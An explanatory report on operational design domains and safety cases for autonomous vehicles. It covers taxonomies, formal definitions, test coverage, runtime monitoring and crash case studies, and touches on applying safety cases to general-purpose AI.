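# Operational Design Domains and Safety Case Templates: Their Use for Autonomous Systems and Their Extension to General-Purpose AI

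## What are operational design domains and safety cases?

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which the makers of an automated system intend it to work. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context. Engineers developed both for machines and industrial plants with a known job, such as carrying passengers or generating electricity. Since about 2024, researchers and AI companies have tried to apply safety cases to AI models that have no single job.

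Under Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026), its taxis in California may run without a driver anywhere in a mapped area, on all types of road, at all speed limits, at any hour and in any rain or fog, but not when snow or ice has built up widely on the roadway. Electrek (2026) lists 18 counties in that area, 12 in the north of the state and six in the south, where most Californians live. Waymo's service covers only part of the area. The California Public Utilities Commission gave the last approval on 14 August 2026, in its *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), and Waymo was then planning to expand gradually, with San Diego next, according to Maxwell's *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area* (2026).

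Waymo also reserves the right to tighten the conditions itself, for instance at certain hours or in certain weather. Each car's automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together do all the driving. If the car encounters conditions outside those in force, the ADS should bring it to a minimal risk condition, a stable state such as a safe stop.

### Why the conditions come first

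No one can judge whether an autonomous taxi is safe without specifying its operating conditions. On 30 September 2021, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (California DMV, 2021) gave two companies permits to charge for autonomous services. Cruise could use surface streets in designated parts of San Francisco between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at up to 30 miles per hour, in conditions no worse than light rain and light fog. Waymo could use roads with speed limits of up to 65 miles per hour in parts of San Francisco and San Mateo counties, in rain and light fog. A spotless record under Cruise's permit would have been weak evidence of a car's safety under Waymo's, because it would have included no driving on fast roads or in midday traffic.

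*Defining the operating environment*, a University of York guide for engineers by Hawkins, notes that cameras work poorly in bright, slanting sunlight and that stopping distances change with water or ice on the road. The same car with the same software can therefore be safe enough on a street at noon and dangerous there at sunset.

SAE International, an association of engineers, publishes the usual definition of an operational design domain (ODD) in J3016, its standard vocabulary for automated driving. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) reproduces it as the "operating conditions under which a given driving automation system or feature thereof ...". These conditions can include limits on place, time of day and environment, and traffic or road features that must be present or absent. The variant "observational design domain" has no established separate meaning.

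The words "or feature thereof" matter because one car can have several ODDs. J3016 sorts driving automation into levels from 0 (none) to 5 (full). From Level 3 upward, the system does all the driving while it is engaged, though at Level 3 a person must stay ready to take over. The ISO edition of the standard, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, includes examples of a Level 3 feature for heavy traffic on access-controlled freeways and a Level 4 feature for a mapped city centre. A manufacturer could put both in the same vehicle, but would need to show separately that each is safe.

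A vehicle can encounter conditions outside its ODD. For example, a taxi whose ODD excludes icy roads can still end up on one. Engineers call the conditions that a vehicle will actually encounter its operational domain (OD). *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) treats the ODD as the subset of the OD in which engineers have built the vehicle to operate safely.

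Including a condition in an ODD also doesn't make a system good at handling it. In May 2026 Waymo stopped driving on freeways after several of its taxis entered sections closed for construction, and it was returning to them by late July (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*). Freeways had been in Waymo's Californian ODD the whole time. A company has to provide separate evidence that its system performs well inside its ODD.

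### The safety case

Writers on AI safety still borrow their definition of a safety case from the British military. *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), a Ministry of Defence standard for contractors, defines a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", which must make a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a product, service or system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". The last phrase connects the safety case to the ODD. For a taxi, the application is carrying passengers by road, and the ODD describes most of the environment.

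The Ministry defines "safe" as free from unacceptable or intolerable levels of harm, so a system can be safe without being harmless. The British standards body's 2023 definition of *safety case* likewise includes the phrase "acceptably safe". Judging what is acceptable requires two more terms, hazard and risk. A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, such as ice on a bridge or a worn brake. Its risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. British defence contractors follow the principle that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable, which means weighing it against the trouble, time and money needed to control it.

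Restricting an ODD can reduce either the likelihood or the severity of harm. Cruise's limit of 30 miles per hour made any collision less severe. Its night-time hours presumably put fewer people in the way of the cars, although darkness also makes people harder to see. Excluding icy roads keeps the taxi off ice altogether, provided the ice is detected.

The safety case came out of British nuclear regulation. A 1957 fire in a plutonium-producing reactor at Windscale led to the country's first Nuclear Installations Act and a nuclear inspectorate (*UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*, Nuclear Engineering International). The *Nuclear Installations Act 1965* consolidated the early law and requires a site licence before anyone installs or operates a reactor on land. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of the safety case to 1965.

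Risktec's *Regulatory reform*, a history by a safety consultancy, traces the wider use of safety cases in Britain and Europe to the industrial disasters at Flixborough in 1974 and Seveso in 1976, and to the rules on major hazards that followed. Other countries and industries adopted the approach later, often after a disaster of their own. A safety case also has to be maintained once it is written. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), a judge's speech to nuclear engineers, starts from the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan in 2006, when leaking fuel met an exposed hot pipe and all 14 people on board died.

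Autonomous vehicles are a recent addition to the fields that use safety cases. In 2021, California asked companies to identify their ODD and to certify that they had tested their vehicles and were satisfied that they were safe. The rules that the state adopted on 28 April 2026 also require manufacturers to prepare a structured safety case for the vehicle's hardware, software and operations, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

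Over this history, regulators also moved slowly away from prescriptive rules. A prescriptive rule specifies a design or procedure for the developer to follow, whereas a goal-setting rule specifies an outcome, and the developer chooses the means and must show that they worked. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) explain in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s cast doubt on design rules, which gave companies little reason to examine the safety of their systems as a whole. Britain's *Defence Standard 00-56 Issue 4*, an earlier edition of the Ministry's standard, was already goal-based.

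Regulation tends to combine prescriptive rules with goals. California requires 50,000 miles of testing at each phase for a light vehicle, but it also requires a safety case, in which the company must explain why those miles and its other evidence show that the taxi is safe enough. Goals give companies more freedom, but they require regulators who can tell a good explanation from a bad one.

### Claim, argument and evidence

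A safety case has three basic parts. An invented fragment of one, for a driverless taxi like Waymo's, shows how they fit together.

- Claim: the taxi will not keep driving on a road that is widely covered with ice.
- Argument: its sensors recognise such ice early enough, and recognition always triggers a safe stop.
- Evidence: results from winter track tests of the ice detector, and from repeated tests of the stopping function with simulated faults.

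The argument is the easiest part to leave out. A reviewer could accept every test result and still object that the track had thick white ice, while the taxi will meet thin, transparent ice at dawn. Engineers call such a stated reason for doubt a defeater. The company would need new tests, a better detector or a narrower ODD to answer it.

Buhl and colleagues also emphasize the argument. They do not count a collection of relevant information or a checklist of good practices as a safety case, because neither explains why the information is enough. They also place the burden of proof on the developer, treating the system as unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise. In a complete case, the claim about ice would help to support a broader claim about bad weather, and so on up to the claim that the taxi is acceptably safe within its ODD. One common notation for drawing this structure is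 Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE).

A safety case has to change when the system does. Feakins and colleagues describe it as a document that developers start when development begins and maintain until they retire the system. Under the California DMV's regulation *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a company that applies to amend its operating parameters must describe an updated safety case. For example, if Waymo wanted to drive on snow, it would have to replace an argument that relied mainly on its taxis avoiding snow.

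Much of the reasoning in a safety case applies from one vehicle to the next, so engineers reuse it. A safety case template sets out claims, arguments and types of evidence, and a developer completes it for a particular system. A template for driverless taxis might have branches for hardware, software and operations, with blanks for the test results. A safety case pattern is smaller and addresses one recurring problem.

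One such problem is what a vehicle should do at the edge of its ODD. Hawkins's guidance contains the elements of a pattern for showing that the vehicle operates safely within the defined conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state, either by stopping safely or by handing control to a human driver. The same three steps would suit both lorries and taxis.

Reusing safety case arguments also carries a risk. Feakins and colleagues object to proposals to turn such arguments into fixed standards, because they think a safety case should stay flexible and specific to its context. A developer who fills in a template without asking whether its reasoning fits the system is back to following a prescriptive rule.

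### Systems without a single use

The discussion so far has assumed a machine with a particular task, but general-purpose AI can do many. A large language model, which is a program trained on huge amounts of text to generate more, can draft a contract, write software and answer a chemistry question. A chess program that beats every human player is still a narrow system because it can only play chess. Buhl and colleagues use the term frontier AI for highly capable general-purpose systems that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced ones.

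People already apply the ODD outside driving. *From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain* (2023) argues that all software has an ODD by virtue of its design. Its example is a small network of connected devices built to carry ten packets of data per second up to a stated level of interference. The paper also acknowledges that completely defining a real system's ODD is often difficult or impossible. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) uses the term for the target environment of AI systems in general, though its definition and main examples still come from driving.

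Under ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems*, the international standard for specifying an ODD, a Level 5 vehicle has an unlimited ODD because it can operate everywhere, though its task is still only driving. *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems*, by researchers at York, divides an autonomous system's context into what it must do, where it must do it and how, and warns that a complete definition could be intractable in a complex, open world. A self-driving taxi's task is known in advance, but a general-purpose model's task is open too, and a list of environmental conditions such as roads and weather cannot define it.

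Buhl and colleagues think a safety case is still possible. They take the operational context broadly, as the setting in which people use the model, including who has access to it and how, and they expect that many users will usually be able to put the model to open-ended use. It is much less clear that so broad a context can determine what engineers should test and when the system should stop, as "any rain, but no widespread ice" does for a taxi. What happens to the operational design domain and the safety case when a system has no single intended use?

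## How is an operational design domain specified and enforced?

Engineers specify an ODD by choosing attributes they can measure, such as rainfall or road type, and stating which values they permit. A condition such as "any rain, but no widespread ice" works only if engineers agree on what counts as widespread ice and the taxi can recognise it. A check inside the vehicle enforces the ODD by measuring the chosen attributes during a journey and triggering a response when their values fall outside the permitted set.

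### From checklists to machine-readable files

An early Californian scheme sorted places into rural, urban and freeway, which proved too coarse. Thorn, Kimmel and Chaka (2018), in *A Framework for Automated Driving System Testable Cases and Scenarios*, proposed a finer one for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency. They reviewed more than 50 sources, including press releases and videos of test drives, and arranged the conditions they found under six headings:

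- physical infrastructure, such as road types, surfaces and lane markings
- operational constraints, meaning speed limits and traffic conditions
- objects, including signs, other road users, animals and debris
- environmental conditions, from weather and light to smoke and dust
- connectivity with other vehicles, traffic lights or a remote operations centre
- zones, such as school areas, roadworks and places with poor satellite positioning

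The headings also serve as a checklist. Thorn and colleagues filled it in for a hypothetical Level 3 feature that drives in traffic jams. The feature may operate only on divided highways (not ramps or city streets), below 37 mph, between clear lane markings, and in heavy traffic with a vehicle ahead to follow. An ODD can thus require a condition that human drivers would rather avoid, such as heavy traffic.

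The 2018 scheme still left many entries to judgement. For example, it separated light rain from heavy rain but did not fix the boundary between them. *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020), a British specification, supplied many of the missing numbers. It suggests defining light rain as less than 2.5 millimetres an hour and heavy rain as 7.6 or more. Night means less than 1 lux of ambient light, and day means more than 2,000. Developers may choose other rain bands, but they must state the period and area over which they average rainfall, because rain can change within seconds and over tens of metres.

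Khastgir also reduced the six headings to three. Scenery covers whatever does not move, environmental conditions cover weather, light and connectivity, and dynamic elements cover traffic and the vehicle itself. A developer who permits a general category permits everything under it, so "roundabouts" without further detail includes double roundabouts and mini-roundabouts, with or without traffic lights.

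ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) kept the three headings and added rules for writing the definition, under which a statement can include a condition, exclude it or make it depend on another. It also defined the target operational domain, the conditions in which people will expect the system to work, and the current operational domain, the conditions around the vehicle at a given moment. BSI has since turned the British specification into a guide to applying the international standard, *PAS 1883:2025*.

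ISO wrote its format for human readers. OpenODD 1.0.0, which ASAM, an association of carmakers, suppliers and toolmakers, released in April 2025, can also be read by computers (ASAM, 2025). Its main contribution is a common data model rather than another list of attributes. Engineers can use it to express a taxonomy, add rules that include or exclude conditions, and exchange the result as structured text, as a spreadsheet or in the language they use for test scenarios. A program can then check whether a planned test falls inside the ODD, or list the tests that a new version of the ODD requires. People still disagree about the terms, however. According to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International, Andreas Richter of Volkswagen told an ASAM seminar in 2026 that the industry is not always clear about the meaning of "ODD", "taxonomy" and "service area".

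A computer also needs a rule for conditions that the ODD doesn't mention. An earlier ASAM concept paper describes two such rules. A permissive rule includes every condition in the taxonomy that the ODD doesn't exclude, while a restrictive rule includes only those it explicitly permits. In the paper's example, a permissive ODD that omits lane width approves the car for lanes 1.5 metres wide. The restrictive rule seems the safer default, because a forgotten entry then keeps the car off a road it could have used instead of allowing it onto one it can't.

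*Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) presents a restrictive version of the ISO taxonomy written in Pkl, a language Apple developed for configuring software. The template gives each attribute a type and, where appropriate, a range. Lane width must be between 2.7 and 3.2 metres, and defaults to 2.7. The direction of travel has no default, so an engineer must choose left or right. The template caps the speed limit at 30. When the researchers entered 31, the program did not produce an ODD and printed the line containing the violated rule.

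Such checks catch slips and contradictions in the file, but they cannot show that a car is safe at 30. Skoglund and colleagues also note that their code does not refer directly to the ISO taxonomy, so someone has to translate carefully between the two. They leave checking the conditions during driving to future work.

### The domain as a set

All these formats describe the same mathematical object. Let A₁ to Aₙ be the attributes, each treated as the set of its possible values. The product A₁ × ... × Aₙ then contains every way of choosing one value from each attribute. The ODD is the subset of those combinations that satisfy a written specification:

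ODD = {(a₁, ..., aₙ) ∈ A₁ × ... × Aₙ : Spec(a₁, ..., aₙ) is true}

*Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* builds a specification from simple statements joined by "and" and "not". Its example has three statements: the road is a motorway, no pedestrians are present, and the speed is below 60 km/h. Each statement concerns a single attribute, so the resulting ODD is a box with one dimension per attribute, and an engineer can choose the permitted values for one attribute without considering the others.

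Most realistic domains exclude some combinations of conditions that are each permitted separately. Khastgir gives the example of a car that may drive at up to 70 mph without rain but at no more than 40 mph with it, so rain and 65 mph are each permitted, but not together. A checklist with one line for rain and one for speed cannot express this rule, but the logical statement "not (rain and more than 40 mph)" can. The formalisation paper leaves conditional statements to later work, although its "and" and "not" operators are enough for this rule. A rule about rain that has lasted ten minutes would need more than these operators, because it refers to duration.

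The formalisation paper calls the whole product the operational domain (OD), which taken literally would include heavy snowfall at 35 °C. A narrower sense, the conditions that a vehicle will encounter, is more useful for deciding where the vehicle needs protection and is close to what ISO calls the target operational domain. In this narrower sense, the OD and the ODD can each include conditions that the other leaves out. A taxi that can drive on snow but works only in San Diego has an ODD that extends beyond its OD. If it cannot drive in San Diego's fog, its OD also extends beyond its ODD. ISO expects the OD to extend beyond the ODD in every practical case, since no definition covers everything that can occur on a road.

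The formalisation paper also objects to the phrase "ODD taxonomy", because a taxonomy lists attributes of the world in which any vehicle might drive, while an ODD belongs to one system and depends on its sensors and design. Two companies can therefore use the same taxonomy and define very different ODDs.

### Six attributes, 15,625 combinations

The formal view also shows how quickly the number of possible tests grows. Suppose engineers describe a car's surroundings with six attributes and give each five possible values.

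| Attribute | Values |
|---|---|
| Road | motorway, A-road, B-road, minor road, car park |
| Rain | none, light, moderate, heavy, violent |
| Speed (mph) | 0–10, 11–25, 26–40, 41–55, 56–70 |
| Light | day, low sun, dusk, lit night, unlit night |
| Surface | dry, wet, standing water, snow, ice |
| Nearest road user | none, car, lorry, cyclist, pedestrian |

Six attributes with five values each give 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. If the engineers exclude violent rain, snow and ice, four values remain for rain and three for the surface, which leaves 5 × 4 × 5 × 5 × 3 × 5 = 7,500 combinations. A limit of 40 mph in any rain removes six of the 20 remaining pairs of rain and speed values, leaving 5,250 combinations. Limiting the car to 10 mph in car parks reduces the total to 4,500.

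The excluded combinations still need some testing. If ice is excluded, for example, the engineers have to show only that the car recognises ice and responds safely. ISO therefore recommends tests outside the ODD and suggests using its definition to sort scenarios into those inside, outside and at the boundary.

Testing 4,500 combinations is possible in simulation but hardly on a track. Engineers can instead use pairwise coverage, which requires every value of each attribute to appear at least once with every value of every other attribute. For the full table, 25 tests are enough. To construct them, engineers can number each attribute's values from 0 to 4 and let the first two attributes, a and b, run through all 25 combinations. They then set the other four attributes to the remainders of a + b, a + 2b, a + 3b and a + 4b after division by 5. Any two of the six values in a test determine a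 and b, so each of the 375 possible pairs occurs exactly once.

Some of those 25 tests break the rules of the ODD, for example by combining rain with 65 mph. Deleting them would also delete permitted pairs that occur in no other test, so the engineers have to build a new pairwise set. The new set needs at least 29 tests, more than the original 25, even though the rules exclude more than two-thirds of the possible combinations. Each of the four higher speed bands must occur in all five kinds of light, which takes 20 tests. Car parks, which are always at the lowest speed, must also occur in all five, which takes another 5. Each of the other four roads needs a test at the lowest speed, which adds 4.

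Pairwise coverage leaves most combinations of three values untested. The 25 tests cover only 500 of the 2,500 in the table. The tests might include heavy rain with a pedestrian by day, a pedestrian on an unlit road in dry weather, and heavy rain on an unlit road with no pedestrian. A camera system could pass all three and still miss a pedestrian on an unlit road in heavy rain. Covering every combination of three values would take at least 125 tests and would still leave combinations of four untested.

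The division into five values also hides differences. In Khastgir's bands, heavy rain runs from 7.6 to 50 millimetres an hour, so one test at 10 millimetres an hour is weak evidence of how a system will perform at 45. An ODD does not describe how other people behave either. ISO treats a pedestrian waiting at the kerb and a pedestrian running into the road as different scenarios within the same ODD.

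Closing all these gaps by driving more miles is impractical. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) cites an estimate that validating automated highway driving could take more than 6.62 billion kilometres. A well-chosen ODD reduces what must be tested, and pairwise testing can find faults that depend on two conditions with relatively few tests. However, passing the pairwise tests does not justify claiming that the car is safe in the thousands of untested combinations.

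### Checking the conditions on the road

Once the car is in service, its software has to determine where it is within this set. Cameras and other sensors measure rain, light and lane markings, a map supplies the road type, and a data link may add weather reports. During trials, Khastgir also allows a safety operator or dispatcher to monitor the conditions. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (2026) explores using vision-language models, which process images together with text, to perceive conditions without task-specific training. A car may lack a sensor for some attributes, and the formalisation paper gives smoke as an example.

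The car's software then compares the measurements with the specification. If the current values satisfy the specification, the car is inside its ODD. ASAM's concept paper calls for a definite yes or no even in doubtful cases, because the software has to act one way or the other.

Comparing current conditions with the ODD's limits can detect a change too late for the car to stay within them. If Khastgir's car with two speed limits is travelling at 65 mph when rain begins, it immediately leaves its ODD, even though its speed and position haven't changed. Braking gently, at 1.5 metres per second squared, it needs about seven and a half seconds and 175 metres to slow to 40 mph, its limit in rain. The check therefore has to anticipate changes, for example by using a rain radar, or the engineers have to show that the car can cope while it slows down. Khastgir recommends responding to imminent changes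 as well as those that have already happened.

Slowing to 40 mph returns this car to its ODD, so the journey can continue. Thorn and colleagues list other ways to continue with reduced functions, such as avoiding difficult manoeuvres or working within a smaller ODD. A Level 3 system can also ask the person in the driver's seat to take over, but that person may not respond in time, so the system also needs a way to handle that case.

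If the car cannot return to its ODD and nobody takes over, it must perform a minimal risk manoeuvre to reach a minimal risk condition. Thorn and colleagues distinguish stopping in the lane from leaving the lane to park. The better choice depends on what has gone wrong and where. A car on a hard shoulder is less likely to be hit from behind than one stopped in its lane, but a car that has lost the sensors on one side may be unable to get there safely. "Minimal" means the least risk available in the circumstances, which can still be considerable on a fast road without a shoulder.

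ISO's standard does not set requirements for monitoring these attributes, so two companies could publish identical ODDs and enforce them very differently. One might check for rain every second with a dedicated sensor, while the other relies on an hourly forecast. A regulator approving an ODD therefore also needs to examine how the company will monitor its conditions.

A car can also fail inside its ODD, so checking the conditions is not enough. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes ODD monitoring from traditional safety monitoring. *Connected Dependability Cage* proposes two further monitors that continuously check the car's perception, one for its function and one for anomalies. It also proposes a second, independent perception system that might not use AI. A disagreement between the two perception systems does not alone show which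 is right, so the design also needs consistency checks and a rule for combining their results. Engineers call such components guards, and a safety case has to argue that they work.

### When the measurements are uncertain

The formal test treats the current conditions as known, but sensors only estimate them. Khastgir's specification includes the ODD of a trial in London's Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park, which permitted rain of up to 10 millimetres an hour. Suppose a rain sensor reads 9, and its errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.5. Without other information, there is about a 25% chance that the true rate is above 10. A program that only compares the reading with the limit would let the vehicle continue.

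To reduce that chance to 5%, the engineers would have to act on any reading above about 7.5. The vehicle would then often stop while still inside its ODD. A better sensor allows a smaller margin. Without one, the engineers have to choose between stopping too often and driving outside the ODD too often. Unnecessary stops are also risky, since each one may leave a vehicle standing in traffic.

Margins of this kind also assume that the sensor measures rainfall over the right period and area. An average over a minute or a square kilometre can be well below 10 while the vehicle is in a burst of 20. The requirement to state the period and area of a rainfall limit therefore matters as much for checking the limit as for defining it.

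Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, replace the yes or no with a degree of confidence. Their example is a car that parks itself and must not hit pedestrians. They start from a hazard, the failure to detect an obstacle, and trace its possible causes back to conditions such as fog, poor light and high speed. They then turn this tree of causes into a Bayesian network, which links variables through conditional probabilities. Experts supply the first probabilities, and data from operation or simulation can refine them. While the car is parking, the software enters the observed conditions as evidence e and calculates the updated probability of a quantity q, such as the reliability of the detector:

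P(q | e) = P(q, e) / P(e)

The result can change gradually as fog thickens or light fades, so the software can use it to slow the car before conditions reach a formal limit, which a yes-or-no check would not allow.

The method still depends on accurate evidence. In the paper's example, when the system detects rain, "rainy" enters the evidence as a certainty. Suppose that a detector finds 99% of pedestrians in dry weather and 90% in rain, and that the sensor reports dry weather when there is still a 30% chance of rain. If the software treats the report as a fact, it estimates that the detector will miss 1% of pedestrians. If it weights both possibilities, the estimate is 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 10% = 3.7%. Engineers can put such weights into a Bayesian network, but first they have to measure how often the rain sensor is wrong, and in which conditions. The formalisation paper also leaves measurement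 error as an open problem.

### From an aircraft to one of its components

The attributes discussed so far describe roads and weather, but a learned component inside the vehicle receives only data. Engineers therefore have to define a second domain for the component and connect it to the first. This problem is particularly clear in aviation, where researchers are developing camera-based systems to help aircraft land.

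Aviation has long attached conditions to operations. Thorn and colleagues describe how authorities divide airspace into classes, some of which an aircraft may need certain equipment, such as a transponder, to enter. These conditions apply to the whole aircraft. Engineers working on a camera-based landing system select the aircraft-level conditions that matter to it, such as visibility, the angle of approach and the distance at which the system must first find the runway. They must then translate these into image properties for the neural network that detects the runway, including brightness, contrast and the size of the runway in pixels.

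Distance is a simple example. Suppose the camera's image is 2,000 pixels wide and spans 60 degrees. A runway 45 metres wide then takes up about 26 pixels at a distance of 3 kilometres, and about 13 at 6 kilometres. If the engineers trained and tested the network only on runways at least 20 pixels wide, its domain ends at about 3.9 kilometres. An aircraft-level requirement to find the runway at 6 kilometres would mean using the network on images well outside the range for which they have evidence.

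A component's domain must cover every input it could receive within the aircraft's ODD. If g(c) is the set of images that the camera could produce in condition c, and D is the network's domain, then g(c) must lie inside D for every c in the aircraft's ODD. Where it does not, the engineers can train and test the network on more images, use a different camera, or narrow the aircraft's ODD, in this case by switching the system on only within 3.9 kilometres. The aircraft's ODD therefore sets requirements for the component, and the component's weaknesses can in turn restrict the aircraft's ODD.

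An aircraft also responds differently from a car at the boundary of its operational design domain. It cannot stop while on approach, so the nearest equivalent of a minimal risk condition might be to abandon the landing and climb away under the pilot's control. According to Thorn and colleagues, experts from both industries have cautioned that the domains of cars and aircraft differ too much for either to learn much from the other. The step from vehicle-level to component-level conditions is an exception, because a car's pedestrian detector, like the aircraft component, receives pixels rather than descriptions such as "heavy rain" or "unlit road".

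Distance is easy to translate into image terms because geometry relates it to pixels, but "clear daylight" is much harder. Images taken in clear daylight can show a pale runway on dark grass, a wet runway reflecting the sun, or fresh markings beside old ones, and the network may handle some of these and fail on others. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* notes that the boundaries of a system's ODD do not always match those of the data that matter to its learned parts. A landing system may therefore need two checks, one on flight conditions and one on the images. Some researchers work in the opposite direction and derive a readable ODD from the data on which a component proved reliable, as in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025). Both approaches still face the problem that engineers often choose machine learning because they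 cannot fully specify the task, and the domain of a learned component is part of that specification.

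## What can a written operational design domain miss?

Engineers write an ODD before the vehicle meets the conditions it describes. It can then fail in four main ways:

- The engineers leave out a condition that affects safety.
- Their categories differ from the features to which a learned model responds.
- The vehicle leaves its ODD without detecting that it has done so.
- The roads or the vehicle's software change after the engineers have written the ODD.

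### A flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo taxi came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the software detected water that might be too deep to cross, and the car slowed but kept going. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the flood swept the car away and that no one was injured. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. Because it owns its whole fleet, the recall means changing software or operating rules, and no customers have to bring in cars for repair.

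The sensors worked in this case, but the taxi had no rule that treated possible deep water on a fast road as a reason to stop. A limit on rainfall would have been a poor substitute, because the depth of water on a road also depends on drainage, terrain and rain that fell earlier or elsewhere. A restrictive ODD, which permits only the conditions it names, does not solve the problem either if its taxonomy has no entry for water depth, because a wet road and a flooded one then have the same description.

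Even a complete list of conditions omits how often each one occurs, which engineers need to know to turn test results into a failure rate. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* illustrates this with a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. In Germany, which has about four cats for every three dogs, the true figure is 90.7%. A pairwise test set has the same weakness, since it might include violent rain as often as dry weather. The paper proposes attaching probabilities to the conditions in the ODD and sampling tests according to those probabilities, but someone still has to name the conditions and estimate their frequencies.

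### Human categories and machine features

In a short 2024 position paper, *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, Ryan and McDermid argue that a learned component has its own operating domain, which may not match the one its engineers wrote down. For an ordinary physical component, the written domain works well. Engineers design the part for a range of temperatures, a simple sensor detects when the temperature leaves that range, and a human operator understands the surroundings in much the same way as the designers. But the patterns a neural network learns need not correspond to concepts such as "rain", "bus" or "pedestrian".

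One of Ryan and McDermid's examples is a photograph of street art on a building, which an image-recognition model labelled as a bus. The other is the death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. An automated test car repeatedly changed its classification of the woman, who was pushing a bicycle, and lost information about her path each time. It did not warn its distracted safety driver. Ryan and McDermid conclude that a more detailed ODD, more unusual test cases and more training data will close some gaps but will not remove the underlying mismatch. That work might also give engineers false confidence.

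These two examples are weak evidence for such a broad claim. The street-art picture is a single error, and every classifier makes some. In Tempe, part of the fault was in how the software handled a change of label. A program that kept the woman's past positions when her label changed could have predicted her path without anyone knowing which features confused the classifier. Still, the examples support a narrower point that Ryan and McDermid also make: the conditions that are difficult for people are not necessarily the ones that are difficult for a model. Engineers who concentrate on fog and heavy rain may never test how the model responds to a van with a life-size cyclist painted on its back.

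Ryan and McDermid propose designing the model with the human-written domain, then examining the trained model to find out where it actually works. Engineers would account for the gaps between the two in their safety analysis and look first for a remedy elsewhere in the system. They would retrain the model only if a gap were dangerous and had no better remedy, because retraining can move the model's boundaries and invalidate the analysis. Ryan and McDermid say they do not know how feasible this is. Someone would have to translate the model's internal representation into statements about roads and people, and decide whether a momentary departure from the model's domain matters.

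An engineer can also test a model on a representative sample to measure its overall failure rate without understanding its features. This works badly for rare features. If painted cyclists appear in one image in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 images has about a 90% chance of containing none.

### Leaving the domain undetected

A written limit does little if the vehicle doesn't enforce it. In May 2016 a driver died on a divided highway in Florida while using Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system, which steers and controls speed while the driver must watch the road. Tesla had told owners to use it only on limited-access highways but had not built in any protection against using it elsewhere, according to CFJC Today's *Investigators cite Tesla Autopilot limits in fatal crash*. Robert Sumwalt, then chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates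 transport accidents, said the system had "worked as designed" but that Tesla had let the driver use it outside its intended environment.

In 2017 the board recommended that all carmakers make such systems unavailable on unsuitable roads (Claims Journal, *NTSB Says Tesla Automation Contributed to 2016 Fatal Florida Crash*, 2017). Two years later Tesla had not replied, while the board rated the other carmakers' responses as acceptable (Fortune, 2019). In March 2019 another Tesla on Autopilot collided with a lorry in Delray Beach, Florida, on a five-mile stretch of highway with about 34 intersections and private driveways. According to Engadget's *NTSB criticizes Tesla Autopilot design in Model 3 crash report* (2020), the board blamed the lorry driver first, but also named Autopilot's unsuitability for such a road as a contributing factor.

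A road type such as "freeway" can be too coarse a category to identify the places where a system could fail. Road type is one of the easier limits to enforce, since a satellite position and a map can usually distinguish a freeway from a road with driveways. But this check would not have prevented the fatal Tesla crash in Mountain View, California, in March 2018, which happened on a freeway. Autopilot steered the car into the paved triangle between the main lanes and an exit, where it hit a damaged crash barrier at about 71 mph. NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) attributes the crash to the system's limitations and to a driver who was probably distracted by a game on his phone, and it lists the assessment of ODD-related risks among the safety issues.

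Some vehicles will cross an ODD boundary before they detect it, so engineers also need to know how quickly performance declines beyond it. The Technical University of Munich's driverless racing team warns in *TUM autonomous motorsport* (2022) that many algorithms fail completely when conditions depart only slightly from the assumptions in the ODD. For example, a planner with a strict limit on acceleration may find no permitted path if a noisy measurement puts the car just above the limit. The team recommends soft constraints, which penalise a violation without forbidding it, and general-purpose algorithms, even though these may perform slightly worse under ideal conditions.

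Stopping or pulling over can also cause harm. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her too. The robotaxi stopped, but because its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, it then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise lost both its deployment permit and its permit to test without a human operator, according to a California State Assembly analysis of autonomous vehicles in the state.

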